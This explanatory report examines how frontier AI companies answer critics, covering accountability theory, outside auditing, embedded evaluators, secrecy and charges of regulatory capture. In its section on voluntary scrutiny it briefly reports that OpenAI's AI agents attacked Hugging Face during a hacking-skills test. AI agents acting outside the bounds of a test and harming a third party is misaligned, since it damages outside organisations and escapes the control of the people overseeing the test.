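# How AI companies answer their critics: accountability, outside scrutiny and public trust

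## What it means for an AI company to answer to its critics

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers in late 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their critics include outside organisations that test the models and find faults, employees who object to decisions, academics who publish awkward results, campaign groups that protest, and public officials who ask questions that a company may or may not have to answer. A critic here is anyone who challenges what a company does or claims, even if the company invited the challenge, for example by hiring a tester. The vocabulary for judging how companies respond comes mostly from moral philosophy, economics and the study of government.

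### What the companies decide

Critics mostly want to influence four kinds of decision. The first is training, which includes how large a model to build, what data to use, which behaviour to reward, and whether to stop if early tests look bad. Outsiders usually learn of a training run only after it ends. The second is internal use. Staff can use a new model on the company's own code and research well before any customer sees it, so a model can cause trouble even if it is never released.

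When releasing a model, a developer also decides who gets access and on what terms. It can later withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it has published. An objection that arrives a week after the weights are published can therefore affect only the next model. Alongside these decisions, developers use safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for misuse, and protecting the weights from theft.

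### Accountability

"Accountability" is sometimes used loosely to mean roughly good behaviour. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower definition that a researcher could check for. He defined accountability as a relation with two sides. One side, the actor, must give an account of what it did and defend it. The other side, the forum, can question the actor and judge its answers, and consequences for the actor may follow. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

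Scholars disagree about the last element. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of consequences, because without it an actor merely provides information, though the forum need never impose any. He also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", because forums can reward as well as blame, and because ombudsmen in many countries win redress for people without any formal power to punish. Consequences can include a fine or a ruined reputation, and another body can impose them, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

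Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, hires a testing organisation to examine a model it plans to release. Larkspur publishes a 150-page safety document, and its head of safety spends two days answering the testers' questions. The testers conclude that the model gives usable help with breaking into hospital networks, and they publish that conclusion. Larkspur thanks them, courteously explains in writing why it weighs the risk differently, and releases the model on schedule. The testers have no say over the release, no regulator can intervene, few customers read the report, and the next year Larkspur hires different testers. Larkspur has explained itself, taken questions and received a judgement, but it faces no consequences, and its managers knew beforehand that it would face none.

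By Bovens's test, Larkspur was open but not accountable. The testers' work would have been part of an accountability relation if a hospital chain had read the report and canceled a large contract, or if a legislator could have summoned the chief executive to explain the decision. The testers themselves would still have had no more power to enforce anything. Accountability therefore depends on who is listening to a critic and what they can do, as well as on the critic's own powers.

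Bovens was writing about European public institutions, and his definition fits private companies less well. Public officials often have a formal duty to report to a court or an auditor, while a company may only have promised to report. Bovens allows informal and even self-imposed obligations, giving voluntary audits as an example, but he excludes actors who are free to give any account they please. Much of what AI companies tell outsiders falls between these two cases. A company has something like an obligation if it has publicly committed to outside testing of every major model and would face real consequences for skipping a test. Publishing a lot does not create an obligation if managers can choose when to publish.

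Accountability is easily confused with transparency and consultation. Transparency gives a forum material to examine, but publishing a document does not ensure that anyone in particular examines it. Consultation happens before a decision, as when a company asks outsiders what its rules should be, whereas accountability concerns what the company has already done. This distinction is less clear in practice, because companies anticipate unfavourable judgments and adjust in advance. The effect of criticism is therefore hard to measure, because a forum that managers fear might produce very few public disputes.

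Bovens also describes two practical problems that apply to AI companies almost unchanged. In the problem of many hands, a decision passes through so many people that an outsider cannot tell who made it. A forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, any member, or each person according to what he or she did, and Bovens thinks the last of these is the fairest. Outside critics of an AI company can rarely do this because the records of who approved what stay inside the company, so they criticise the company or its chief executive instead. In the problem of many eyes, different forums want different things. Publishing a model's weights, for example, would please many independent researchers but alarm an official who worries about misuse. No company can satisfy both, so one accused of ignoring its critics may have listened to other critics.

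### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. She called simply seeking more trust "a stupid aim", though people who want companies to be more open often say that openness builds trust. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him, and he stole their savings. People can also trust too little. O'Neill's earlier lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) gives the example of parents who refused the measles vaccine for their children because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than the disease.

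To decide whether to give or withhold trust, then, people have to judge trustworthiness. For O'Neill, this means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular respect. She might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Likewise, an AI company may be careful with customers' data but careless about giving testers enough time, so a question about whether people trust the company should specify what they would trust it to do. Here, "warranted trust" means trust based on evidence that a company is reliable, as distinct from trust that is merely high.

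Opinion polls about AI companies record attitudes, which may not reflect the evidence. In 2009 O'Neill found it startling that polls generally reported falling trust across decades of ever stricter accountability, but by 2013 she was telling her audience that polls over time gave little evidence of a decline. This slight inconsistency doesn't undermine her argument, which never depended on whether trust was falling. In a note to a later article, *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), she grants that consumer rankings can help people place trust, but only where a representative sample rates a standardised product. A frontier AI model probably doesn't qualify, because developers update their models often and the risks that worry critics most are ones an ordinary user would never encounter.

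O'Neill thinks accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give people who are not experts usable evidence about whether they do. A system can do one and fail at the other. Medical consent forms protect hospitals from liability, but many patients cannot understand them. School league tables are easy to read, but only because they treat marks in all subjects as equal, which few people believe. An AI company's risk report, in which the company argues how large the risk from its models is and why, can go wrong in both ways. Only specialists can follow the full report, and a one-line safety score hides the assumptions that a reader would need to question. O'Neill does not think an institution can solve this problem by offering audits to professionals and public relations to everyone else.

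O'Neill's most useful example is the shop where she buys her socks. She trusts it because it takes them back without questions, which makes it vulnerable to her. On this view, a company gives good evidence of trustworthiness when it gives others the means to embarrass it, for instance by letting embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company with access to its systems) publish findings it dislikes. The analogy holds only to the extent that the vulnerability is real. A customer can return the socks the next morning, but an evaluator has no comparable power if the company must approve the report or if the evaluator never hears of the incident worth reporting.

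Even a good system of accountability leaves people to take something on faith. According to a lecture on trust that the University of Cambridge hosts online, people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. Someone who cannot test an AI model probably cannot check the testers' work either.

### Exit and voice

Critics differ in what they can threaten. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes how people react when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, argue or organise, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at once, which gives voice some time to work.

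A customer of an AI company can exit easily wherever a rival sells something similar. The company loses money but learns little, because a cancelled subscription doesn't show why the customer left. An employee has more to lose by leaving, including salary, colleagues, perhaps shares, and any influence over what the company does next. The company may lose more as well if the employee has rare skills, and an employee's voice is much better informed than a customer's. A citizen who has never used the product has no exit. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, people who never bought anything from its maker lose electricity. They can only use voice, through elections, courts, newspapers or protest.

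Exit and voice also interfere with each other. When the parents who complain most move their children to private schools, public school officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Similarly, an AI company whose most worried researchers resign could hear fewer objections at its next meeting about a release. Former employees can still speak from outside, where they may reach a larger audience, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them from criticising the company.

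Scholars disagree about how much power voice has without a credible threat to leave. According to Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously*, some recent work in Hirschman's tradition concludes that people have power only when they can leave easily, so the way to help weaker people is to give them more choices. Schoppa thinks this overlooks how difficulty in leaving can push people to act together. The disagreement matters for AI because bystanders cannot leave. If power comes only from easy exit, they have no leverage over AI companies, however many chatbots there are to choose from. If Schoppa is right, they may gain some by organising. Organising is hard, as Hirschman noted in later reflections on his book, because everyone shares the benefit and each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Some people, though, find striving for a public good rewarding in itself. One would therefore expect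 active campaigners to be few and unusually committed, so their small number is a poor guide to how many people agree with them and is not evidence that they are wrong.

### Who the critics are

The table lists six groups and the channel each normally has. It generalises a good deal, since rights differ by country and contract.

| Critic | Usual channel | Source of leverage | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
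| Third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models or examine safety practices) | Tests and reviews by agreement with the company | Technical authority; sometimes access that others lack | The company grants the access and may limit what they publish |
| Employees | Internal objection, resignation, reports to officials or the press | Inside knowledge; skills the company needs | They risk their jobs and pay, and owe duties of confidentiality |
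| Independent researchers | Papers and public tests of released products | Freedom to choose the question; peers can check the result | They see little beyond what any user sees, and the company can close their accounts |
| Campaign groups | Protest, open letters, lobbying, lawsuits | Publicity and numbers | They have little inside information, and the company seldom owes them a reply |
| Users and business customers | Complaints, cancelled subscriptions and contracts | Revenue | Each sees a small part of the whole, and most act alone |
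| Officials with legal powers | Demands for information, investigations, fines, court orders | Compulsion | They need a law that covers the conduct and staff who understand it |

Only officials can routinely force a company to answer and impose consequences for a bad answer, though a very large customer sometimes comes close. Everyone else depends on another party to impose the consequences, as the testers did in the Larkspur case, so the groups often work in sequence: an employee tells a journalist, a campaign group takes up the story, and a legislator calls a hearing. Bovens noticed the same weakness in what he calls social accountability, which interest groups and public panels try to exercise over agencies. He left it as an empirical question whether these arrangements amount to full accountability, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing.

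### Five questions to ask of any criticism

The evidence about AI companies comes in very different forms, from contracts and resignation letters to test results and court filings. Five questions help to organize it. They are original to this report but clearly draw on Bovens.

1. Could the critic learn the facts?
2. Could the critic publish them?
3. Did the company answer?
4. Did it change its conduct?
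5. Did the change reduce harm?

Larkspur's testers can learn what happened, publish their findings and get an answer from the company, but this does not change the company's conduct. An employee who knows about a danger but has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to publish what they know. A campaign group can publish whatever it likes but may have no way to learn what happened inside the company.

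Not every criticism should change what a company does. Critics are sometimes wrong, and a company that shows why and carries on as before has done what it should. The answer to each question also doesn't depend on the answer to the one before it. For example, a private warning can change a decision even if nobody publishes anything about it.

The questions about conduct and harm are also much harder to answer than the rest. A company that delays a release after a bad report might have delayed it anyway because it lacked computing power or the product was not ready. Its managers have reason to credit their critics if that makes them look responsive, or to deny the critics' influence if admitting it makes them look weak. Showing that the delay made anyone safer also requires estimating what harm the model would have caused in the meantime, and whether a rival's model would have caused it instead.

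## Three views on how open AI companies should be to critics

Most arguments about how open AI companies should be start from one of three positions. Some people want companies to invite scrutiny voluntarily, through contracts with testers and their own promises. Others think criticism matters only when a law backs it. Still others want to limit critics' access and influence, to protect secrets or because they think the critics have interests of their own. Many people combine these positions or move between them. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a voluntary commitment the first step of his plan in September 2026 and published an outline for legislation at the end of November.

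### Scrutiny by agreement

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for letting outsiders examine AI companies. It calls for independent auditors to use confidential material to check developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge their practices against agreed standards. More than 40 people signed the paper, several of whom work for organisations that test AI models.

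Brundage and colleagues begin with companies' blind spots. People who build something together can stop voicing doubts and start explaining warnings away, until failure becomes hard to mention. Outsiders don't share the group's assumptions, and they may know things the staff don't, for example about biology or hacking. Brundage and colleagues cite as evidence tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. These tests show that outsiders can find real faults, but not how many of those faults the companies' own testers would have caught in time.

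The paper next argues that a developer has a conflict of interest, because it wants to release a capable model quickly and also decides whether that model is too dangerous to release. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early so that the launch can go ahead. An outside auditor has no launch date to meet, though it may well want the developer to hire it again.

Auditors who work with several companies can also apply what they learn at one to the others. An auditor who has seen four other companies can tell whether a developer's safeguards are unusually weak, which the developer cannot tell from its own records alone. What auditors learn from the most advanced models may also help makers of weaker ones, whose products could pose the same dangers a year later.

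Companies could in principle get some of these benefits by publishing more, but Brundage and colleagues think publication alone is not enough, because some details should stay confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. O'Neill has a similar worry about documents that only specialists can follow. The solution Brundage and colleagues propose is similar to financial auditing, in which someone qualified reads the private records and publishes a conclusion that others can use.

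How far an audit's conclusion can be relied on depends on what the auditor took on trust, so the paper proposes four assurance levels. At the lowest, which according to the paper is the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could they rule out serious deception by the company, and the paper says nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors would get more access to private information and look more closely at how the company as a whole manages risk.

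An agreement lasts only while both sides want it, so the paper also argues that audits benefit companies. A company that passes one may find it easier to sell to governments and hospitals, buy insurance, or prove in court that it took reasonable care.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives some of the same reasons for using outside testers, describing them as protection against "blind spots" and "self-confirmation". Its most informative example concerns gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. The company wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders have the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outside assessors to criticise its method. They recommended changes over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some and gave its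 reasons for rejecting others.

Judging by OpenAI's own account, that is a good way to answer a critic. But the assessors changed how the company measured the risk, which is easier for a company to accept than advice against release.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants outsiders to have a more permanent place. He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He thought this was urgent because AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, and because in July, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once, and Amodei called on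 governments to require the same of other companies.

Anthropic already published risk reports and similar documents running to hundreds of pages. But Amodei admitted in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) picked out this line as the essay's most important concession. An evaluator inside the company can compare such documents with what people there do. Amodei also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that companies should set standards together while legislators work, because laws take time and AI moves quickly.

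Amodei also thinks good practice spreads without compulsion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this the "Race to the Top". Something similar seemed to happen in September, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment for his company.

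Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors "are only there because the government requires them", a requirement backed by heavy fines. He thought a closer comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He quoted another critic's complaint that METR, the testing organisation Amodei had named as an example, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

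Karpf is right that the banking precedent supports supervision by law, and that Amodei used it to support an arrangement a company could cancel. But Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei asks governments to impose the same requirement on everyone. Brundage and colleagues also want public authorities to accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. These writers see voluntary agreement partly as a way to start before there is a law.

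Starting this way could help or hinder later laws. Brundage and colleagues expect early customs about access and disclosure to shape what formal oversight can realistically require. Those customs might show that deep access is workable, which would give legislators a model to copy, or they might fix a low standard that the companies chose. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

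Competition is a harder problem for the voluntary approach than bad faith. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that even if every company believes a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to slow down first, because it may lose customers, investors and researchers with each week of delay. She points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Brundage and colleagues concede that if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public still faces the risks from the rest.

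Amodei came to agree. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he argued in the November essay that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a blunter sentence from Amodei's essay: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

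### Scrutiny backed by law

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" on the day Amodei's November essay appeared, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which goes well beyond scrutiny. But many people who would reject the ban agree with him that laws are better than blog posts.

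J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued at a panel in Washington in September 2026 for independent government oversight instead of relying mainly on evaluators that technology companies fund. Shafaq News' *Tech leaders debate AI safety and regulation* reports that he wanted an independent regulator like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to examine advanced systems before companies deploy them. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that in August Public Citizen had accused AI companies of warning about cyberattacks after blocking the regulation that might have helped.

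The comparison with the NTSB doesn't quite fit Branch's proposal. The NTSB investigates crashes after they happen, publishes what it thinks caused them, and recommends changes. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve an aircraft design or ground a fleet, and an agency that examined AI models before release would be more like the FAA. Both kinds of agency might be useful. An investigator that can demand records but cannot punish anyone still has considerable influence if other bodies act on its findings, much as Bovens said of auditors whose reports reach a parliament.

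Amodei had himself used the FAA as a model in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He also asked for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and an agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes. He had been more cautious in January, when he advised governments in *The Adolescence of Technology* to intervene "as surgically as possible" and expected a mixture of voluntary action and binding rules. But he also listed AI companies among the main risks, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted.

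His November outline has five parts:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators with employee-level access would work inside each company.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors.
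- The government could stop training or deployment when a model's abilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not kept up.

Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow parts of this. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behaviour. It also plans to try a waiting period before using a new model for AI research. According to InfoCom, that period is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Competition probably explains the difference, since a company that waits three months falls behind unless its rivals wait too. If so, the difference gives a rough idea of how cautious a willing company will be when caution puts it at a disadvantage.

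A law can bind companies that would never volunteer, and it stays in force when a chief executive changes his mind. It can also make false statements to inspectors an offence. None of this requires a new agency. Karpf cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability, so that a careless company could still be sued even if it obeyed the new rules.

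People who want a law also worry that a friendly audit can be worse than none. If a company picks its auditor, and the auditor needs the work, the audit may reassure people who would otherwise have stayed suspicious. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that also collapsed, as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public thinks a clean audit means there is no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. An AI audit that tested a model for a week and never looked at the company's training records could easily leave the same false impression.

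But Enron also shows that a legal requirement is not enough by itself. US securities law already required Enron to have an audit. Boeing, too, had a regulator before the crashes of its 737 MAX. *Frontier AI Auditing* attributes the Boeing failure to excessive self-certification and deference, with commercial pressure overriding safety. In both cases the law required a check, but the company had too much influence over the people who carried it out. A law that made AI audits compulsory but let each company hire any auditor it liked would repeat the arrangement Karpf complains about. So the details he asks for, such as who pays and who can dismiss the evaluators, matter as much as whether the scheme is compulsory.

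The main objection to relying on the state is that it may not oversee AI companies well. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough specialists or keep up with new kinds of model. They would also prefer not to give one institution all the power over AI oversight. They therefore want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision. Their proposal includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

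Rules can also lead companies to do only the minimum required. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law, SB 53, and kept another that it treats as the real one. He doesn't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that an unwilling company couldn't game. He still wants the requirement, and asks who would audit the reports and what would make the audits enforceable.

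Some of the proposed limits would be hard to check from outside. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers to talk of "pacing" rather than a pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a similar point by comparing AI with arms control. Treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count them, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. This difficulty is a reason to want evaluators inside the company, whoever sends them, because a regulator with nobody there would have to take the company's word.

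The larger problem for this position in early December 2026 was that the federal law it needs did not exist. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled and that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January. They could then pass a bill, but President Trump had called the industry's push for regulation a "hoax".

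### Protecting secrets and security

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep some things from critics. A rival could save months of work if it learned how a model was trained. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Publishing exactly how a company blocks questions about biological weapons could help someone get past the block. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies should keep many such details private, and they expect developers to publish less about some risks to keep the information from criminals. But they think assessors will therefore need to see more private material. If a company keeps a dangerous model for internal use or selected customers, outsiders can learn little about it by testing the public products.

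OpenAI welcomes testers but controls what they reveal. Its assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it does this so that people can learn about safety "without compromising confidential information or intellectual property". By default it gives assessors models that it intends to make public, and it offers deeper access, such as a model without its usual refusals, only when it judges that a test requires it.

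Anthropic may have found that being open is difficult even with good intentions. Mowshowitz praised its promise of employee-level access and OpenAI's later one, but wrote in December that neither company had fully delivered. He thought this was because even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect, which makes real access expensive and annoying.

Secrecy is a problem because the company usually decides what counts as a secret. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published, "confidential information" includes the assessors' own work product and the terms of the agreement, neither of which is obviously a trade secret. OpenAI also checks publications for factual accuracy. This can help readers, but a company that can withhold approval until it agrees with the facts has more power than it needs to protect its inventions.

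Practice in other industries suggests that companies can let outsiders see sensitive information without publishing it. Businesses show their private accounts to auditors and possible buyers, and they pay specialists to break into their computer systems and report how they did it. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI, such as letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive files on the company's premises. The full report could go to the board, and sometimes to a regulator, while everyone else gets a shorter version.

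The need for secrecy therefore gives a company a stronger reason to limit what critics publish than to limit what they see. It still gives some reason to limit access, because each additional person with access to the model weights is someone a spy might bribe or whose laptop a thief might steal. But few of the questions critics ask require the weights. An evaluator who wants to know whether managers overruled the safety team needs emails and minutes, which are mostly embarrassing rather than dangerous.

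### The charge of regulatory capture

Other people want to limit critics' influence because they don't think the critics are neutral. They allege "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually works this way. According to The New Indian Express, Trump voiced the same suspicion in September, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

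Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, collects several versions of the charge. The technology investor Gavin Baker said, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." He believed Amodei was sincere but noted that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as regulatory capture. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley also pointed out that the leading companies could gain from a slowdown they negotiated themselves, because it might preserve their lead.

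The safety groups have also come under suspicion. Olson reports that many of them employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff, accept free use of the companies' models, and take money from funders worried about human extinction. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, goes much further, alleging that Anthropic and its associates in some way control every institution Amodei's rules would rely on. The ties Olson lists do not establish that claim, because past jobs and shared funders can bias people without giving anyone control.

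"Capture" covers at least three claims here, and the evidence for them differs. One is that the critics have interests, which is plainly true of some, but it is true of their accusers too. Investors in a company that competes with Anthropic have money at stake in the rules, and so do businesses that save money by using freely available models from China, which new rules might restrict. If having an interest disqualified people, hardly anyone who understands the subject could speak. It is better to ask how much a finding depends on trusting the person who made it. Who paid for a published test of a released model matters little, because anyone with an account can rerun it. The evaluator's independence matters a great deal when a report is based on confidential files, because nobody outside can check it.

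The claim that rules burden small companies is more serious. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue. To avoid this problem, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply key provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis at Lawfare, startups dispute that this spares them, and their actual experience matters more than a bill's wording. That seems right, so neither the exemption nor the complaint settles whether the rules burden small companies.

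Whether a slowdown would freeze the leaders' positions depends on its design. If every company agreed to improve its models at the same reduced rate, the leader would stay ahead. But a waiting period that applied only above a certain level of ability would let other companies close the gap, because the leader would reach that level first and have to wait. Amodei's 60 to 90 days could work in this second way, but Sacks and Gurley have reason to fear an agreement among the leading companies on a common limit to how fast they improve their models.

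Amodei's defenders reply that he asked for similar rules when Anthropic was behind, and saanyaojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* notes that OpenAI was clearly ahead at the time. This is decent evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't show what the rules would do. A sincere person can propose a rule that happens to protect his company. Baker and Karpf both accept that Amodei is sincere but still distrust his proposals.

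Karpf and Sacks both think Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic. Karpf concludes that public authorities should enforce the law harder, while Sacks treats it as a reason to reject new oversight. The premise supports both conclusions about equally well, so they must disagree about something else, probably how likely a government agency is to stay independent of the companies. A company with a similar suspicion of its critics has reason to ask who funds them and to let in more than one evaluator, but not to ignore what they find. OpenAI has gone further than asking, by sending subpoenas to nonprofit groups that criticised it.

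### Whether openness gets punished

Another argument for holding back is that openness can put a company at an unfair disadvantage. Critics can quote the failures it publishes, while companies that publish nothing may look safer than they are. The attack on Hugging Face is a possible example. OpenAI disclosed it, METR investigated, and the details soon appeared in newspaper columns and in a rival chief executive's essay about why the whole industry should slow down. But the victim was another company, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the attack quiet for long.

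Brundage and colleagues describe something similar as "adverse selection". Careful developers pay for safety work, less careful ones make similar claims at lower expense, and customers who can't tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful ones more. Under those conditions, responsible companies might give up safety work, or at least stop publishing the results. Amodei predicts the opposite in his account of the Race to the Top, in which recruits and sometimes customers reward the company that does more.

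Neither side offers much more than examples. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and Mowshowitz points out that recruits may tell a company what they think it wants to hear. Mowshowitz's own reaction to the companies' risk reports is slight evidence that openness doesn't only bring trouble. He finds the reports embarrassing for the companies and often alarming, but says he is grateful for them. An expert reader can give a company credit for candour, though someone who sees only the headline probably won't.

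If a careful company does suffer for its openness, it suffers because its rivals stay silent. Letting every company say less would remove that unfairness, but so would requiring them all to report the same kinds of incident in the same way, and only the reporting requirement would inform the public. The argument is therefore a better case for a common legal duty to report than for secrecy. Under such a duty, a company with more incidents than its rivals would still, rightly, look worse.

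### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement would remain no matter how much evidence people had, because they differ about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth and about whether too much power in companies is worse than too much power in governments. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence could help answer.

| Disputed question | Why the answer matters | Evidence that would help |
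|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators report bad news about a company that chose or paid them? | If not, scrutiny by agreement needs a different source of money, and so might a compulsory scheme | Comparisons of findings under different ways of choosing and paying |
| How much must companies really hide? | Real dangers justify limits, while mere embarrassment doesn't | What evaluators asked for, what companies refused, and what they removed from reports |
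| Can employees tell outsiders about problems without losing their jobs or pay? | Evaluators may never find a problem that nobody mentions to them | Contract terms, legal protections and what happened to people who spoke |
| Do companies treat uninvited critics fairly? | A company that answers only the critics it selected may hear only mild criticism | Replies, account bans, lawsuits and subpoenas |
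| Do companies change costly decisions after criticism? | If they change only wording and methods, voluntary scrutiny does little about the largest risks | Cases where a company delayed or cancelled something and the timing points to the critics |
| Does outside scrutiny reduce harm? | If it doesn't, the cost and the loss of secrecy buy very little | Faults that insiders had missed, and incidents before and after the fixes |
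| Do oversight rules protect the leading companies? | This decides how much weight the capture charge deserves | Compliance costs, and whether smaller companies catch up under the rules |
| Does openness bring trust or punishment? | Companies are unlikely to stay open for long if only their silent rivals benefit | Changes in trust, sales and recruitment after companies disclose failures |

The answers also depend on what voluntary access is compared with. An evaluator whom Anthropic could dismiss is a weaker check than a bank supervisor, but in late 2026 no US law placed a similar supervisor inside AI companies. Someone who wants such a law can still support voluntary access in the meantime, unless it leads legislators to think the problem is under control. Supporters of voluntary agreements expect them to prepare the way for a law, while Karpf expects them to serve the companies, and it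 is too early to know whether either is right.

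## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluators

When a company hires its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to choose the milder of two fair descriptions of a result, even if the company doesn't ask it to. The company can hire someone else next time, and the evaluator may also need it for early access to unreleased models or free use of products that are expensive to run. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

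Choosing an evaluator and paying one are different powers, though AI companies usually hold both. In many countries, learner drivers pay for their own driving test. This rarely corrupts the result, because learners can't pick the examiner and pay the same fee whether they pass or fail. If driving schools could choose the examiner, they would soon find the lenient ones, and examiners who wanted work would have a reason to be lenient.

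Something like this may happen with credit ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Other differences between the agencies might explain this. In their own study, the economists avoided that problem by choosing at random which companies would lose the power to hire their auditor.

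### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The scheme was strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the state pollution board recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

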